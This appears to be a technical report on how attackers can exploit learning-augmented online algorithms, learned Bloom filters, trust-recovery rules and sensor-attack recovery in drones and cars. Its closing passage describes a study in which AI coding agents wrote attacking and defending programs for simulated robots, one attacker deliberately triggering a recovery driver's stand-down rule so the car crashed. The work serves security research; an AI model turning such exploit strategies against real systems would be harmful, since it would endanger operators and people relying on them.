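The budget algorithm is harder to judge. OnlineMin uses the same random priorities in several decisions, so an attacker who has seen some evictions may know something about later ones. The proof also compares the algorithm's cache with OnlineMin's, and predictions that depend on these priorities might affect that comparison.

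| Algorithm | Bound, 16 pages | Bound, 1,024 pages | May predictions react to earlier random choices? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard | 8.8 | 17 | Apparently |
| Prediction budget, reset to 1 | 5.4 | 9.5 | Unclear |
| Coin toss, λ=1/2 | 13.5 | 30 | Yes |

All these bounds fail if the attacker can also adapt the requests to what the algorithm does. The coin-toss method still has a ratio of at most k, because Marker's rules limit it to k misses per phase however the coins fall. No algorithm can guarantee a lower ratio against such an attacker.

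Watching helps an attacker less in matching problems, to which Dallot and colleagues also apply their method. In one example, workers arrive one at a time and the algorithm must assign each to a free job or turn them away. The best randomised algorithm without advice fills at least 63% as many jobs as the optimum. An attacker who sees the assignments can send a worker who could do either of two jobs, then one who can do only the job just taken, so that the algorithm fills one job instead of two. But an algorithm that never turns away a worker who could take a free job always fills at least half as many jobs as the optimum. Seeing the random choices can therefore lower the guarantee from 63% to 50%, whereas in a large cache it can raise the ratio more than a hundredfold.

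### What response times reveal

Attackers can tell whether a requested page was already in the cache by timing the response, even though they don't usually have a list of the cached pages. The system responds quickly if the page is in fast memory and more slowly if it has to load the page first.

Timing responses is less useful than seeing the cache's contents, because requesting a page to test it also loads it. Suppose an attacker uses 17 pages against a 16-page cache that runs Guard, and Guard has just made a random eviction. The attacker requests one of the old pages that might be missing. If the response is fast, the missing page is equally likely to be any of the remaining candidates. If it is slow, Guard has loaded the requested page and evicted one of the remaining candidates at random. Either way, the attacker's next guess is no better than it would be without timing.

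Timing might help the attacker somewhat when several pages are missing, since it shows how many of them the attacker has already found. But to force the ratio k, the attacker needs to find the missing page without disturbing the cache. A status query might allow this if it reports whether a page is in the cache but doesn't load it or count as a request. A monitoring page that lists recent evictions might also allow it. Operators can restrict access to both. Making every hit as slow as a miss would also hide the contents, but it would remove most of the benefit of caching.

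An attacker who can predict the random choices doesn't have to observe the cache. Software usually produces random numbers from a starting value called a seed. If the seed is a fixed number in published code, an attacker who knows the request sequence can run a copy of the system and see which page is missing at every step. The cache is then deterministic to the attacker, who can force the ratio k. An operator can prevent this with a cryptographic random-number generator and a secret seed, which is consistent with Kerckhoffs's principle because the seed is easy to replace. A secret seed does not help if the system discloses each eviction after making it.

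### Caching tests without an attacker

Chen and colleagues tested the algorithms in both papers on memory traces from SPEC CPU2006, a standard collection of programs, with 16 places in each section of the cache. They used two simple predictors. PLECO estimates the probability that a program will request a page soon, and POPU assumes that a page will be requested as often as it has been so far. The table shows the average number of misses relative to the optimum.

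| Algorithm | PLECO predictions | POPU predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Evict the least recently used page (no predictions) | 1.478 | 1.478 |
| OnlineMin (no predictions) | 1.396 | 1.396 |
| Follow predictions blindly | 1.404 | 1.261 |
| Predictive Marker | 1.335 | 1.312 |
| Prediction budget, reset to 1 | 1.249 | 1.220 |
| Guard | 1.226 | 1.203 |

Guard had slightly fewer misses than the budget algorithm, although its worst-case bound is higher. The two results come from separate papers, but the comparison is probably fair because the papers report almost identical figures for the algorithms they both tested. With a third predictor, which learns which pages an optimal policy would evict, Guard's average was 1.171, compared with 1.281 for following that predictor blindly.

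No attacker took part in these tests. The predictors made ordinary mistakes, and in further experiments Chen and colleagues added random noise to the true request times or flipped correct labels at random. Blind trust has no robustness guarantee, but it performed well and beat Predictive Marker with POPU's predictions.

Guard's measured ratio of about 1.2 is therefore weak evidence of how it performs under attack. With a 16-page cache, an attacker who controls both the requests and the predictions can force a ratio of about 8.6 without watching the system. Chen and colleagues construct such a sequence of requests and predictions to show that their bound is tight. Each phase introduces one new page, and a false prediction makes Guard evict the old page that will be requested again soonest. The optimal policy misses only once every two phases.

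### Secret keys in learned Bloom filters

A secret can remain useful in some data structures even after an attacker has seen many results. A Bloom filter is a compact test of whether an item belongs to a set. It answers yes for every member, but also for a small share of other items, called false positives. Databases use these filters to avoid searching a disk for records that don't exist, so a false positive causes an unnecessary search. *Adversary Resilient Learned Bloom Filters* (Almashaqbeh, Bishop and Tirmazi, 2024) cites evidence that crafted false positives can slow lookups by a factor of up to 8 in the database RocksDB and up to 2 in LevelDB.

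A learned Bloom filter saves memory by putting a model in front of a smaller backup filter. If the model classifies an item as a likely member, the structure accepts it immediately. Otherwise the backup filter decides, so the structure never rejects a real member. In a filter for malicious web addresses, an attacker can make small changes to a harmless address, such as removing the "s" from "https", until the model wrongly accepts it. Securing the backup filter doesn't stop this, because these queries never reach it.

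Almashaqbeh and colleagues define security through a game between an attacker and the filter:

1. The attacker chooses the set, and the system builds the filter and trains the model.
2. The attacker sends queries one at a time, seeing each answer before choosing the next. In the strongest version of this game, the attacker can also inspect the model and the stored filter, but not the secret keys.
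3. The attacker names an item that is not in the set and that they have not yet queried. They win if the filter answers yes.

The filter is secure if no attacker with realistic computing power can win with probability noticeably higher than the intended false-positive rate. This attacker is fully adaptive, unlike the attacker in the caching proofs, who fixes the requests in advance.

Their first construction, PRP-LBF, uses the model only to sort items into two groups, each with its own backup filter. Before an item reaches a filter, the system scrambles it with a pseudorandom permutation, a reversible transformation that looks random to anyone without the key. The attacker can influence which filter handles a query, but can't predict a new item's scrambled form. The guarantee does not depend on the model's accuracy, so it holds even if the attacker has poisoned the training data.

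The proof compares the keyed permutation with a truly random one. With a random permutation, the attacker learns nothing useful about the answers to new queries. An attacker who did noticeably better against the real system could tell the two permutations apart, which a secure permutation rules out. Secure permutations exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, but most of modern cryptography assumes they do.

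The second construction, Cuckoo-LBF, also has two groups but stores a short keyed fingerprint of each item instead of using a conventional Bloom filter. Almashaqbeh and colleagues prove it secure in a different game, in which the attacker may decline to name an item. For an intended false-positive rate of 1%, a correct guess earns 100 points and a wrong one loses about 1.01, so random guessing earns nothing on average.

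The option to pass matters if a filter occasionally enters a bad state. Suppose a filter has a 0.5% chance of being built so that it answers yes to everything. An attacker who has to guess every time gains little from this, but one who can recognise the bad state can pass until it occurs and then win every time. Real attackers can usually choose when to strike, so the game that allows passing seems closer to practice. It is not known whether PRP-LBF is secure in that game.

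To be secure, PRP-LBF needs a second backup filter as large as the first, plus 256 bits of memory for two keys of typical length. A conventional Bloom filter needs only one key to get similar protection, so the learned version is worthwhile only if its model saves enough memory to offset the second filter.

Almashaqbeh and colleagues calculated when this happens for a list of 1.7 million web addresses and 2 megabytes of memory. PRP-LBF had fewer false positives than the secure conventional filter when less than about half of the queries came from an attacker. The calculation assumes that the attacker splits queries equally between the two backup filters. If one filter has a higher false-positive rate, an attacker can send every query there, so the proof guarantees only that higher rate. In tests on real malicious addresses without an attacker, the learned versions had fewer false positives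 than the conventional ones in almost every case when memory was scarce, but this advantage disappeared when memory was plentiful.

The security game also leaves out repeated queries. Its attacker must name an item they have not queried before, but a real attacker can reuse one that has already worked. At a false-positive rate of 1%, finding a false positive takes about 100 queries on average. Both constructions always give the same answer to the same query, so the attacker can then trigger that false positive as often as they like. An operator could keep a short list of known false positives and check it first, or limit repeated queries. The guarantees also apply only to sets that don't change after the system builds the filter, whereas many databases add records continually.

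## The cost of switching and of revising decisions

When a system stops using its prediction, the fallback has to start from whatever state the system is in. For example, the cache may be full of pages kept because of the prediction, or half the jobs may already be running on the wrong machines. The classical guarantee for the fallback usually assumes a fresh start, so a proof for the whole system has to account for the difference.

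The harm from the inherited state depends on recourse, which is the number or cost of earlier decisions that an algorithm revises. Some decisions are final, such as buying skis. A cache eviction can be reversed, but reloading the page counts as a miss. Some models don't add revisions to the algorithm's cost, but revisions may take considerable time or resources in a real system, and an attacker can force many of them.

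### When decisions are final

Suppose two taxis are waiting on a straight road, at kilometres 0 and 10. Two passengers call one after the other, and the dispatcher cannot recall a taxi once it has set off. A forecast recommends a taxi for each passenger. The cost is the distance the taxis drive to reach the passengers.

The operator wants a consistency of 1.5. The first passenger calls from kilometre 2.1, and the forecast recommends the taxi at kilometre 10, which is the right choice if the next passenger calls from kilometre 0. If the forecast is right and the dispatcher ignores it, the taxis drive 12.1 km when 7.9 km would have been enough. That ratio of 1.53 is above the target, so the dispatcher has to follow the forecast to meet it.

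If an attacker wrote the forecast, the second passenger calls from kilometre 10 instead. The taxis then drive 17.9 km, 8.5 times the optimum of 2.1 km. The dispatcher can see that the forecast was wrong as soon as the second call comes in, but by then only one taxi is left to send.

*The Price of Near-Perfect Consistency in Online Metric Matching with Predictions* (Ali, 2026) proves that with two taxis and consistency 1+ε, the best possible robustness of a deterministic rule is 1+4/ε, or 9 in this example. Each additional taxi multiplies the largest term in the bound by 2/ε.

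| Taxis | Best possible robustness, consistency 1.5 | Best possible robustness, consistency 1.1 | Classical guarantee without forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 41 | 3 |
| 3 | 41 | 841 | 5 |
| 4 | At least 169 | At least 16,841 | 7 |
| 5 | At least 681 | At least 336,841 | 9 |

With five taxis, a dispatcher who insists on near-optimal performance under good forecasts has almost no protection against bad ones. With two taxis, choosing between them at random improves the robustness at consistency 1.5 from 9 to 3 against an attacker who fixes the calls in advance. But for any fixed number of taxis, the bound still grows with the same power of 1/ε. A dispatcher who accepts a consistency of 9 can get much better protection by using the switching method of Antoniadis and colleagues, because its robustness grows only logarithmically with the number of taxis.

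### Following the cheaper of two caching policies

*Better and Simpler Learning-Augmented Online Caching* (Wei, 2020) uses the fact that a cache can reverse its evictions. It gives a simple rule for switching between a policy that follows forecasts blindly and LRU, which evicts the least recently used page. The system simulates both policies and counts each one's evictions. On a miss, it evicts a page that is absent from the simulated cache of the policy with fewer evictions so far. When the other policy takes the lead, the real cache moves towards that policy's cache one eviction at a time instead of copying it all at once.

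Apart from an additive constant, the real cache has at most twice as many misses as the better of the two policies, so its competitive ratio is at most 2 when the forecasts are perfect. LRU's competitive ratio is k, the number of pages the cache holds, so the combination's robustness is 2k, or 200 for a 100-page cache. Wei also proves that no deterministic algorithm can have a better dependence on the prediction error, up to constant factors.

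The factor of 2 comes from *Competitive Paging Algorithms* (Fiat, Karp and colleagues, 1991). Suppose the real cache evicts a page that the leader's cache lacks. The real cache loaded that page in response to a request, so the leader's cache also held it at that time, and the leader must have evicted it since. Each real eviction therefore matches a different eviction the leader has already made.

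The evictions matched to one policy happen only while that policy has the lower count, so they cannot outnumber the evictions made by either policy. The same holds for those matched to the other policy, so the two sets together come to at most twice the better policy's total.

An attacker who knows the rule can reach this factor of 2 by making the lead alternate between the two policies. In one example, the cache has room for three of the four pages *a* to *d*, and ties go to the forecast policy. At the start, the real cache and the forecast policy's cache hold *a*, *b* and *d*, and LRU's holds *a*, *b* and *c*, with *c* the least recently used. The attacker repeats the requests *c*, *d*, *a*, *b*, *d*, *c*, *b*, *a*, and falsely forecasts that every second page requested will not be needed again for a long time.

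| Request | Policy that misses | Leader afterwards | Page the real cache evicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| *c* | Forecast | LRU | *d* |
| *d* | LRU | Forecast (tie) | *a* |
| *a* | Forecast | LRU | *b* |
| *b* | LRU | Forecast (tie) | *d* |

The real cache always evicts the page that the attacker requests next, so it misses on all 1,000 requests. The optimum would have missed about 250 times, which makes the ratio about 4, within the robustness bound of 6 for a three-page cache. But LRU alone would have missed only about 500 times, as would the other policy.

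The attacker doesn't need to watch the system, because the rule is deterministic. Nor can a cleverer deterministic rule guarantee a lower factor for every pair of policies. Fiat and colleagues construct two policies that never miss on the same request, and an attacker who always requests the page missing from the real cache can then force the factor of 2. Randomising can bring the factor close to 1 against an oblivious attacker, again at the price of an additive term. (Guard and the prediction-budget algorithm avoid this comparison of totals altogether.)

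### A charge for every switch

Wei's bound counts only evictions. In the example, the lead changed 1,000 times in 1,000 requests. This does no further harm in a cache that moves only one page at a time, but in other systems each switch may involve loading a different model, moving data or restarting a service.

The deterministic switching rule of Antoniadis and colleagues changes methods much less often. It doubles the cost limit at every switch, following the first method until that method's simulated cost exceeds 1, then the second until its cost exceeds 2, then the first until its cost exceeds 4.

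Suppose a system can process each job by either of two methods, and every switch costs 10. The attacker makes each job cost 1 under the method in use and nothing under the other. The table compares the rules after 1,000 jobs, including an intermediate one that switches when the current method is 10 behind.

| Rule | Switches | Total cost | Cost of the better method alone | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
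| Switch at every change of lead | 1,000 | 11,000 | 500 | 22 |
| Switch when 10 behind | 50 | 1,500 | 500 | 3 |
| Wait for costs to double | 10 | 1,100 | 487 | 2.3 |

After 10,000 jobs, the first rule has switched 10,000 times and the doubling rule only 13. But the doubling rule can stay with the worse method for a long time. After 770 jobs in the same attack, the system's total cost, excluding switches, is 770, three times that of the better method. If switches were free, switching at every change of lead would be better, with a ratio of 2. The doubling rule can also keep a system in its fallback long after an attack has ended.

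The proof by Antoniadis and colleagues counts the cost of moving from one method's state to the other's. Both methods start in the same state, so the distance between them never exceeds the sum of their costs. This keeps the cost of the combined algorithm within 9 times that of the better method. With three methods, the factor is 14.5.

The proof doesn't include a fixed charge for each switch, which would apply however close the two states are. The number of switches grows only logarithmically with the cost, so an operator can add this charge separately without much effect on the total. Under Wei's rule, these charges can grow as fast as the number of requests, so with a fixed charge of 10 per switch, the factor of 2 no longer bounds the total cost.

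Ali shows that the same limit on the distance between states holds for the taxi problem. This gives a randomised combination that costs at most 1+ε times as much as a policy that follows correct forecasts, with no additive term for long distances. But its robustness factor relative to the classical method grows like e^(2/ε), which is almost 500 million at ε=0.1. Ali also proves that no combination relying only on this distance limit can reduce the 2 in the exponent.

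### Reassignment without a limit

Huang and Teh (2026), in *Online Fair Division with Upgrade Recourse*, study a problem where being allowed to revise decisions changes what an algorithm can guarantee when predictions are false. Each new processor must be assigned to one of several teams as soon as it arrives. The aim is to give every team a large fraction of its maximin share, which is the value the team could secure by dividing all the processors into as many bundles as there are teams and keeping the worst bundle.

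If assignments are final, no algorithm can guarantee any positive fraction. Huang and Teh allow reassignment under either of two rules. With item-level upgrades, a team gives up a device only for another that it values at least as much. With bundle-level upgrades, a team may trade several devices for one, as long as the total value of its devices doesn't fall.

Suppose two teams agree on the value of every device, and the forecast is for 100 devices worth 1 each, followed by one worth 100. If the forecast is right, the maximin share is 100, and both teams can get it only if one ends up with the large device and the other with all the small ones. Under item-level upgrades a team can never have fewer devices than before, so the team waiting for the large device can hold at most one small one in the meantime.

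The attacker then makes the last device a small one too. One team keeps its 99 devices, and the other ends up with 2. The maximin share is now 50, so the second team gets 4% of it. This fraction shrinks towards zero as the number of small devices grows.

Huang and Teh prove that, under item-level upgrades, an algorithm that gives every team its full share when the forecast is right cannot guarantee any share when the forecast is wrong. For two teams, an algorithm that guarantees a fraction α of the full share under correct forecasts can guarantee at most 2(1−α) under arbitrary ones. A 90% guarantee under correct forecasts therefore limits the guarantee under arbitrary forecasts to at most 20%.

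Bundle-level upgrades remove the problem for two teams. Each team can take 50 small devices, and if the large one arrives, one team trades its 50 for it. Huang and Teh give an algorithm for two teams that achieves the full share whatever the forecast. For three or more teams, they can guarantee more than half the share without using forecasts, but no deterministic algorithm can guarantee more than 10/11 of it under arbitrary forecasts.

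These guarantees protect the value of what each team holds, but the model neither penalizes nor limits reassignments. The item-level algorithm makes at most m(m−1)/2 of them for m devices, and an attacker who controls the order of arrival can force this maximum. If two teams take turns choosing and each new device is better than all the earlier ones, every arrival moves every earlier device to the other team, which adds up to 4,950 moves for 100 devices. No team ever loses value, but if each move interrupts an experiment, the teams may get very little work done.

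### Free removals and limited reinsertions

In the online knapsack problem, items of different sizes arrive one at a time, and the goal is to fill a fixed capacity as fully as possible. *Leveraging Recourse and Size Bounds for Online Knapsack with Removable Items* (Fotakis, Gourvès and colleagues, 2026) lets the algorithm discard stored items without limit and counts only reinsertions, which bring back an item that was rejected or removed earlier. The table gives the largest share of the optimum that a deterministic algorithm can guarantee. Most of these results come from earlier work that the paper builds on.

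| Revisions allowed | Guaranteed share of the optimum |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Removals | 61.8% |
| Removals and 1 reinsertion | 66.7% |
| Removals and 2 reinsertions | 75% |
| Removals and 3 reinsertions | 80% |

If an algorithm can't revise its decisions, an attacker can send a tiny item first. If the algorithm rejects it, the attacker sends nothing else. If the algorithm accepts it, the attacker next sends an item that needs the whole capacity and so no longer fits.

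Fotakis and colleagues improve these figures when the size of the items has a known limit. For example, one reinsertion is enough to guarantee 75% if no item takes up more than five eighths of the capacity. They also describe a version that uses a predicted size limit. It matches an algorithm that knows the limit if the prediction is right, and performs worse by only a small factor if the prediction is wrong. Removals make this possible, since an algorithm that cannot revise its decisions has no guarantee under arbitrary predictions.

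An attacker can make the algorithm use up its reinsertions early. Suppose a store holds 100 GB and the algorithm may reinsert one discarded file. Files of 39.1, 61 and 39.1 GB arrive in that order. The algorithm has to replace the first with the second, because otherwise it would have only 64% of the optimum. When the third file arrives, the algorithm can drop the 61 GB file and bring back the first, storing 78.2 GB. If it does, the attacker sends a 39 GB file, which would fill the store exactly alongside the 61 GB file, but the algorithm has no reinsertion left to retrieve that file. If the algorithm keeps the 61 GB file instead, the attacker stops after the third file. Either way, the algorithm ends up with about 78% of the optimum.

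Free removals let the attacker force an algorithm to write far more data than it keeps. Fotakis and colleagues give an algorithm that uses only removals and needs no size limit. Suppose the attacker sends it files of 61.7 GB, 61.6 GB and so on down to 50.1 GB. No two of these fit together and none is large enough alone to meet the 61.8% target, so the algorithm keeps the smaller file each time, replacing the stored file at every arrival. It ends up with 81% of the optimum, well above its guarantee, but it has written about 6,500 GB to store 50. Smaller steps between file sizes would force more writing.

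Fotakis and colleagues mention a model by Han and colleagues in which each removal has a cost. The guarantees in that model approach only 50% as the cost goes to zero.

### When one component feeds another

Tampering with one component of a pipeline can raise the optimal cost of the next, and the components' own robustness bounds do not limit this increase. The same increase can occur without tampering, even when the first component performs perfectly by its own measure.

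For example, two servers each have a cache for 100 pages, and users request 200 different pages equally often. If each server handles a fixed set of 100 pages, the misses stop once both caches are full. If a router instead sends each request to the less busy server, it balances the load perfectly, but each server receives requests for all 200 pages, and even the optimal eviction policy keeps missing. The router and the eviction policy each have a competitive ratio of 1 on their own inputs, yet the ratio of total misses to the fewest possible is unbounded.

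To restore a bound, the operator has to limit how much the first component can raise the second one's optimal cost. Zhao and colleagues give a condition for systems whose cost is the sum of their components' costs. The components' optimal costs, on the inputs they actually receive, must always add up to at most a known factor times the optimal cost of the whole system. The system's robustness is then at most that factor times the largest component robustness.

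Suppose the best possible cost of a two-stage pipeline is 100, with 40 for the first stage and 60 for the second, and both stages are 3-robust. An attacker falsifies the first stage's prediction. That stage then costs 120, the most its robustness bound allows, and passes on a problem whose optimal cost is 600. The second stage can then cost 1,800, which brings the total to 1,920, or 19.2 times the optimum. If the operator can prove that the two stages' optimal costs never add up to more than 125, whatever the first stage does, the total is at most 3 × 125 = 375, or 3.75 times the optimum.

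In the caching example, the operator could meet this condition by assigning each page permanently to one server. The load would be balanced less evenly across servers when some pages suddenly become popular, but the router could no longer make the caches' problem harder.

A randomised second stage needs a further condition because its guarantee must hold given everything that has happened before. A router that can see which pages are in the cache could, without malice, choose requests as an attacker watching the system would. Zhao and colleagues therefore require either randomness independent of earlier events or a guarantee that holds against adaptive inputs.

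Smoothness also requires a limit on how much errors grow between stages. If an error of 1 in one stage's output can cause an error of 5 in the next stage's input, an attacker who can cause an error of 2 at the start can cause an error of 10 at the second stage and 50 at the third. An attacker may therefore be able to do serious damage at the last stage with a budget that looks harmless at the first.

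### The cost of making predictions

Almost all these guarantees assume that predictions cost nothing. For instance, Guard's analysis gives constant extra work per request, but this excludes the time the predictor takes. Zhao and colleagues propose adding a cost for each prediction to the algorithm's total. They still compare that total with an optimum that needs no predictions.

If the optimum for 10,000 requests is 500 misses and each request needs a forecast that counts as a hundredth of a miss, the forecasts add 0.2 to the competitive ratio. That is probably acceptable in ordinary use. But an attacker can then request a cached page a million times. This causes no misses, but the extra forecasts count as much as 10,000 misses and add 20 to the ratio.

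The prediction format that Antoniadis and colleagues use avoids this attack. Their predictor recommends which pages the cache should hold, and the system needs a new prediction only when a requested page is not among them. Repeated requests for a recommended page therefore require no new predictions. Zhao and colleagues also describe caching algorithms that consult the predictor on only a small share of requests.

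Rules that compare costs also have to keep simulating the prediction-follower while the system is using its fallback, so the operator keeps paying for predictions that the system doesn't follow. *Mixing predictions for online metric algorithms* (Antoniadis, Coester and colleagues, 2023) gives a method for combining several predictors, including a version that queries only one at a time. That version saves money but gives the system less information about how well the other predictors would have done.

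## Recovery after an attack

A system that keeps generating predictions during fallback needs a rule for when to follow them again. A competitive ratio doesn't measure how well the system recovers, because it compares total costs over a whole run. Two runs with the same ratio can differ greatly in how long the harm lasts and whether performance ever returns to normal.

A service with a robustness of 3 and an optimal cost of 1 an hour may cost up to 3,000 over 1,000 hours. It could reach that total by costing 3 in every hour. It could also run at the optimal cost for 900 hours and then cost 21 an hour for the last 100, or run at the optimal cost for 500 hours and then never recover, costing 5 an hour for the remaining 500.

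The bound limits when the damage can happen. An online algorithm has no information about when the run will end, so its bound has to hold at every hour. A cost of 21 would break the bound in the first hour. But after 900 perfect hours, the service is 1,800 below its limit, and a sudden attack can use up all of that. The theorem therefore permits more damage in a short time when the calm before an attack has been longer.

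Duration has to be measured separately. *Adversarial Attacks and Detection in Visual Place Recognition for Safer Robot Navigation* (2025) studies robots that locate themselves by matching camera images. Besides the average position error, it reports the longest unbroken run of attacked images and the share of images during which the robot drove at an unsafe speed. Some harm also continues after the attack ends. For example, keys planted in the learned index ALEX stay there and keep slowing it down.

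### When to trust the prediction again

The employer filling k posts never returns to the predictions after a large error. An attacker can therefore force only one switch, but after a single false prediction the employer also loses any further benefit from the predictions. That is acceptable when the run is short and the fallback is nearly as good, but much less so for a service that runs for years.

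Guard, the caching method that protects pages after a sign of error, clears its record of those errors at the start of each phase. Once the false predictions stop, the protection they caused therefore lasts only until the next phase. An attacker who continues can do the same damage in every phase, but the robustness bound already accounts for this.

In the prediction-budget algorithm for caching, trust in the predictions depends on their recent results. Predictions that avoid misses restore trust quickly, but an attacker cannot save up units of the budget for a larger attack.

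Many systems instead use a predictor's whole record to learn how far to trust it. Wei's caching rule, for example, follows whichever of two policies has had fewer evictions so far. If good forecasts have given the forecast policy 1,000 fewer evictions than LRU, the classical policy, an attacker can cause 1,000 more evictions than LRU would have had before the system switches. The guarantee of at most twice the better policy's misses still holds, because it counts the evictions saved earlier. Using the whole record also delays recovery. If an attack leaves the forecast policy with 1,000 more evictions than LRU, the system stays with LRU until good forecasts have made up the difference.

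Hedge, a standard method for combining predictors, gives each one a weight that shrinks as its losses add up. Zhao and colleagues note that Hedge's total loss exceeds that of the best predictor by an amount that grows only with the square root of the number of rounds. In its basic form, though, the weights depend on the same running totals, so a predictor with a long good record again takes a long time to lose its weight. A small excess loss does not by itself imply a competitive ratio, which requires a separate proof linking the losses to the algorithm's cost, including the cost of changing state.

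| Rule | What restores trust | Does a long calm period allow a larger attack? |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent switch | Nothing | No |
| Reset at each phase | The start of the next phase | No |
| Budget earned back | Avoiding misses | No |
| Trust from the whole record | Enough good predictions to repair the record | Yes |

### Rebuilding trust before striking again

A shorter memory limits how much trust an attacker can build up, but it makes the attack easier to repeat. Suppose a system follows its predictor as long as at least 90% of the recorded predictions were right, and keeps scoring the predictor while using the fallback. The attacker can choose whether each prediction is right.

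| Record used | Wrong predictions followed in a row | Right predictions needed to regain trust |
|---|---|---|
| Whole record, after 1,000 right predictions | 112 | 8 |
| Whole record, after 10,000 right predictions | 1,112 | 8 |
| Last 100 predictions, all right | 11 | 90 |

If the algorithm uses the whole record, it trusts the predictor again after only eight right predictions, but stops after the next wrong one. The attacker has to supply about 1,000 more right predictions before another long attack. If the algorithm uses the shorter record, the attacker can make 11 wrong predictions, wait 90 rounds for the algorithm to trust the predictor again, and repeat this indefinitely. An attacker who wants never to trigger the fallback can make 10 wrong predictions in every 100.

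To rebuild trust, the attacker has to supply correct predictions, which help the operator. If each correct prediction gains the operator 1 unit and each wrong one loses 5, following a predictor that is right 90% of the time still produces a net gain. If a wrong one loses 50, the predictor has to be right just over 98% of the time for the operator to break even, so a rule that restores trust at 90% accuracy lets the attacker cause a net loss.

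Even the right threshold fails if the stakes vary, because the attacker can give correct predictions for trivial requests and wrong ones for high-stakes requests. It is therefore safer to record how much is lost on each request than to count correct answers.

The record must also be up to date. Zhao and colleagues point out that the true outcome may be known only after the decision, or never. If outcomes arrive 50 rounds late, the system with the shorter record follows 61 wrong predictions instead of 11. Late outcomes can still help retrain the predictor, but they cannot undo a final decision.

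### An attacker who keeps coming back

The time spent in the fallback affects both the operator's losses and the attacker's effort. Suppose an attack does damage D over d rounds before the system detects it. The system then spends M rounds in the fallback, where it loses g more per round than it would by following a good prediction. An attacker who knows the rule attacks again as soon as the system returns to using predictions. Each cycle lasts d+M rounds, with an average loss of (D+gM)/(d+M) per round.

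The table uses D=50, d=5 and g=1 over 10,000 rounds. Its last column is for an attacker who can corrupt only 50 rounds in total, which is enough for ten attacks.

| Rounds in the fallback (M) | Average loss, constant attacks | Share of rounds the attacker corrupts | Loss per corrupted round | Average loss, ten attacks at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.00 | 33% | 12 | 0.06 |
| 100 | 1.43 | 4.8% | 30 | 0.15 |
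| 500 | 1.09 | 1.0% | 110 | 0.55 |
| Permanent | 1.00 | 0.05% | 2,009 | 1.00 |

Against constant attacks, a longer fallback is always better here, because the loss is only 1 a round during the fallback and would be 10 a round without it. But a longer fallback also makes the attacker's work easier. At M=10, the attacker has to corrupt a third of all rounds to keep the loss at 4 a round. At M=100, corrupting fewer than 5% of rounds keeps the system in its fallback almost all the time, and each corrupted round does two and a half times as much harm as at M=10.

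The best fixed fallback is very long if the attacker can strike without limit and very short if the attacker has only a few attempts. The operator usually doesn't know which is true, and an intermediate value such as 100 is not the best choice in either case.

The operator could start with M=10 and double it after every attack. Three attacks then cause a combined loss of 220, compared with 180 if M stays at 10 and 450 if it stays at 100. Constant attacks cause a loss of only slightly more than 1 per round. But ten attacks are enough to keep the system in its fallback for nearly the whole run, so the attacker with 50 corrupted rounds causes as much loss as one without a limit. The operator could shorten M again after a calm period, but a patient attacker would wait for that before attacking again.

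Improving other parts of the system avoids some of this trade-off. Halving the damage per attack lowers the average loss under constant attacks from 4 to 2.33 at M=10, but only from 1.43 to 1.19 at M=100. Halving the extra loss from using the fallback lowers the average only from 4 to 3.67 at M=10, but from 1.43 to 0.95 at M=100. An operator who plans to stay in the fallback for a long time therefore gains more from a better fallback, and one who returns quickly gains more from faster detection.

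### Recovery from false sensor readings

In a vehicle or an industrial plant, an attack changes the physical state, so the system has to return to a safe state before it can resume normal work. *Robust and Efficient AI-Based Attack Recovery in Autonomous Drones* (Ortiz Barbosa, Burbano and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual design, in which a controller designed for performance normally flies the drone and a recovery controller takes over when the system detects an attack. In the paper's example, false satellite signals make a drone overestimate its altitude and descend. The recovery controller replaces the false readings with altitudes calculated from a physical model and returns the drone to a safe height.

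Their method reached the safe height faster and more accurately than two earlier ones. They leave for future work how the drone should decide that the attack has stopped and the normal controller can take over again. In the repeated-attack model, this decision corresponds to choosing M.

That decision can be difficult even when detection works. *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) compares two ways for a robot to judge which sensors are under attack. One uses alarms alone, and the other also sends test signals to the robot's controls and checks how the sensors respond. After an attack on a position sensor had ended, the alarm-only version still treated that sensor as suspect, because a continuing attack on a motion sensor could have explained the same alarms. Both versions failed less often than the existing methods, which failed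 in all 50 runs when the attacks lasted longer, and the version with test signals did best. An attacker might exploit the ambiguity by continuing a weak attack on one sensor to keep the robot from relying on another.

#### Fixed triggers and adaptive attackers

Recovery can look very reliable in tests where the attacker doesn't plan around the trigger. *Diagnosis-guided Attack Recovery for Securing Robotic Vehicles from Sensor Deception Attacks* (2022) presents DeLorean, a system that identifies the sensors under attack and estimates their values from past data and the remaining sensors. It correctly identified 96% of attacked sensors, with 5% false positives, and completed every mission under stealthy attacks.

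*TRACER* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the one ahead. The attacks falsified the measured distance, speed and relative speed. TRACER uses these readings to calculate how strongly a standard driving model would react to a small change in each quantity. It starts recovery if any of these three sensitivities leaves the range seen in attack-free driving. The trigger worked reliably in tests of six attack scenarios.

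The range stays fixed after calibration, and TRACER calculates the three values from the readings it receives, including false ones. An attacker who knows the range can therefore look for false readings that keep the values inside it. More varied normal driving in the calibration data leaves the attacker more room, much as a lower false-alarm rate does under a chi-squared test.

*Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms* (2026) considers an attacker who adapts to the detector while sending false satellite positions to whole groups of drones. Recovery relied on independent position references, called anchors. In simulations with eight drones, it kept the position error to 0.39 metres while the satellite position drifted by 10.1 metres. When the attacker made most of the change late in the attack, detection took 5.7 times as long. A detector designed for the worst case reduced the drift that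 could go unnoticed from 4.80 metres to 0.36 metres. To defeat it, the attacker would need to control most of the active anchors or make a false position look exactly like a true one to them.

#### Attackers who have read the recovery code

*Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (Benaharon, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of this report's question. AI coding agents wrote programs to attack and defend two simulated robots over eight generations. After each generation, each side received the other's tested code and the results, then revised its own programs. The attackers could send false messages inside the robots' software, which is more access than many sensor attacks need.

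The first robot was a car on an empty 60-metre road. In each generation, one defence faced five attackers. In the second generation, none of the five runs reached the goal. The defender then added a recovery driver that bypassed the false messages and operated the controls directly, and all five runs succeeded.

This recovery driver stood down if it detected another program sending commands to the same controls. In the fourth generation, an attacker who had the code sent such commands on purpose, so the recovery driver stood down and the car crashed. A result of five successes out of five had lasted one generation. Over the 40 runs, the car reached its goal 18 times, ran out of time 16 times and crashed 6 times.

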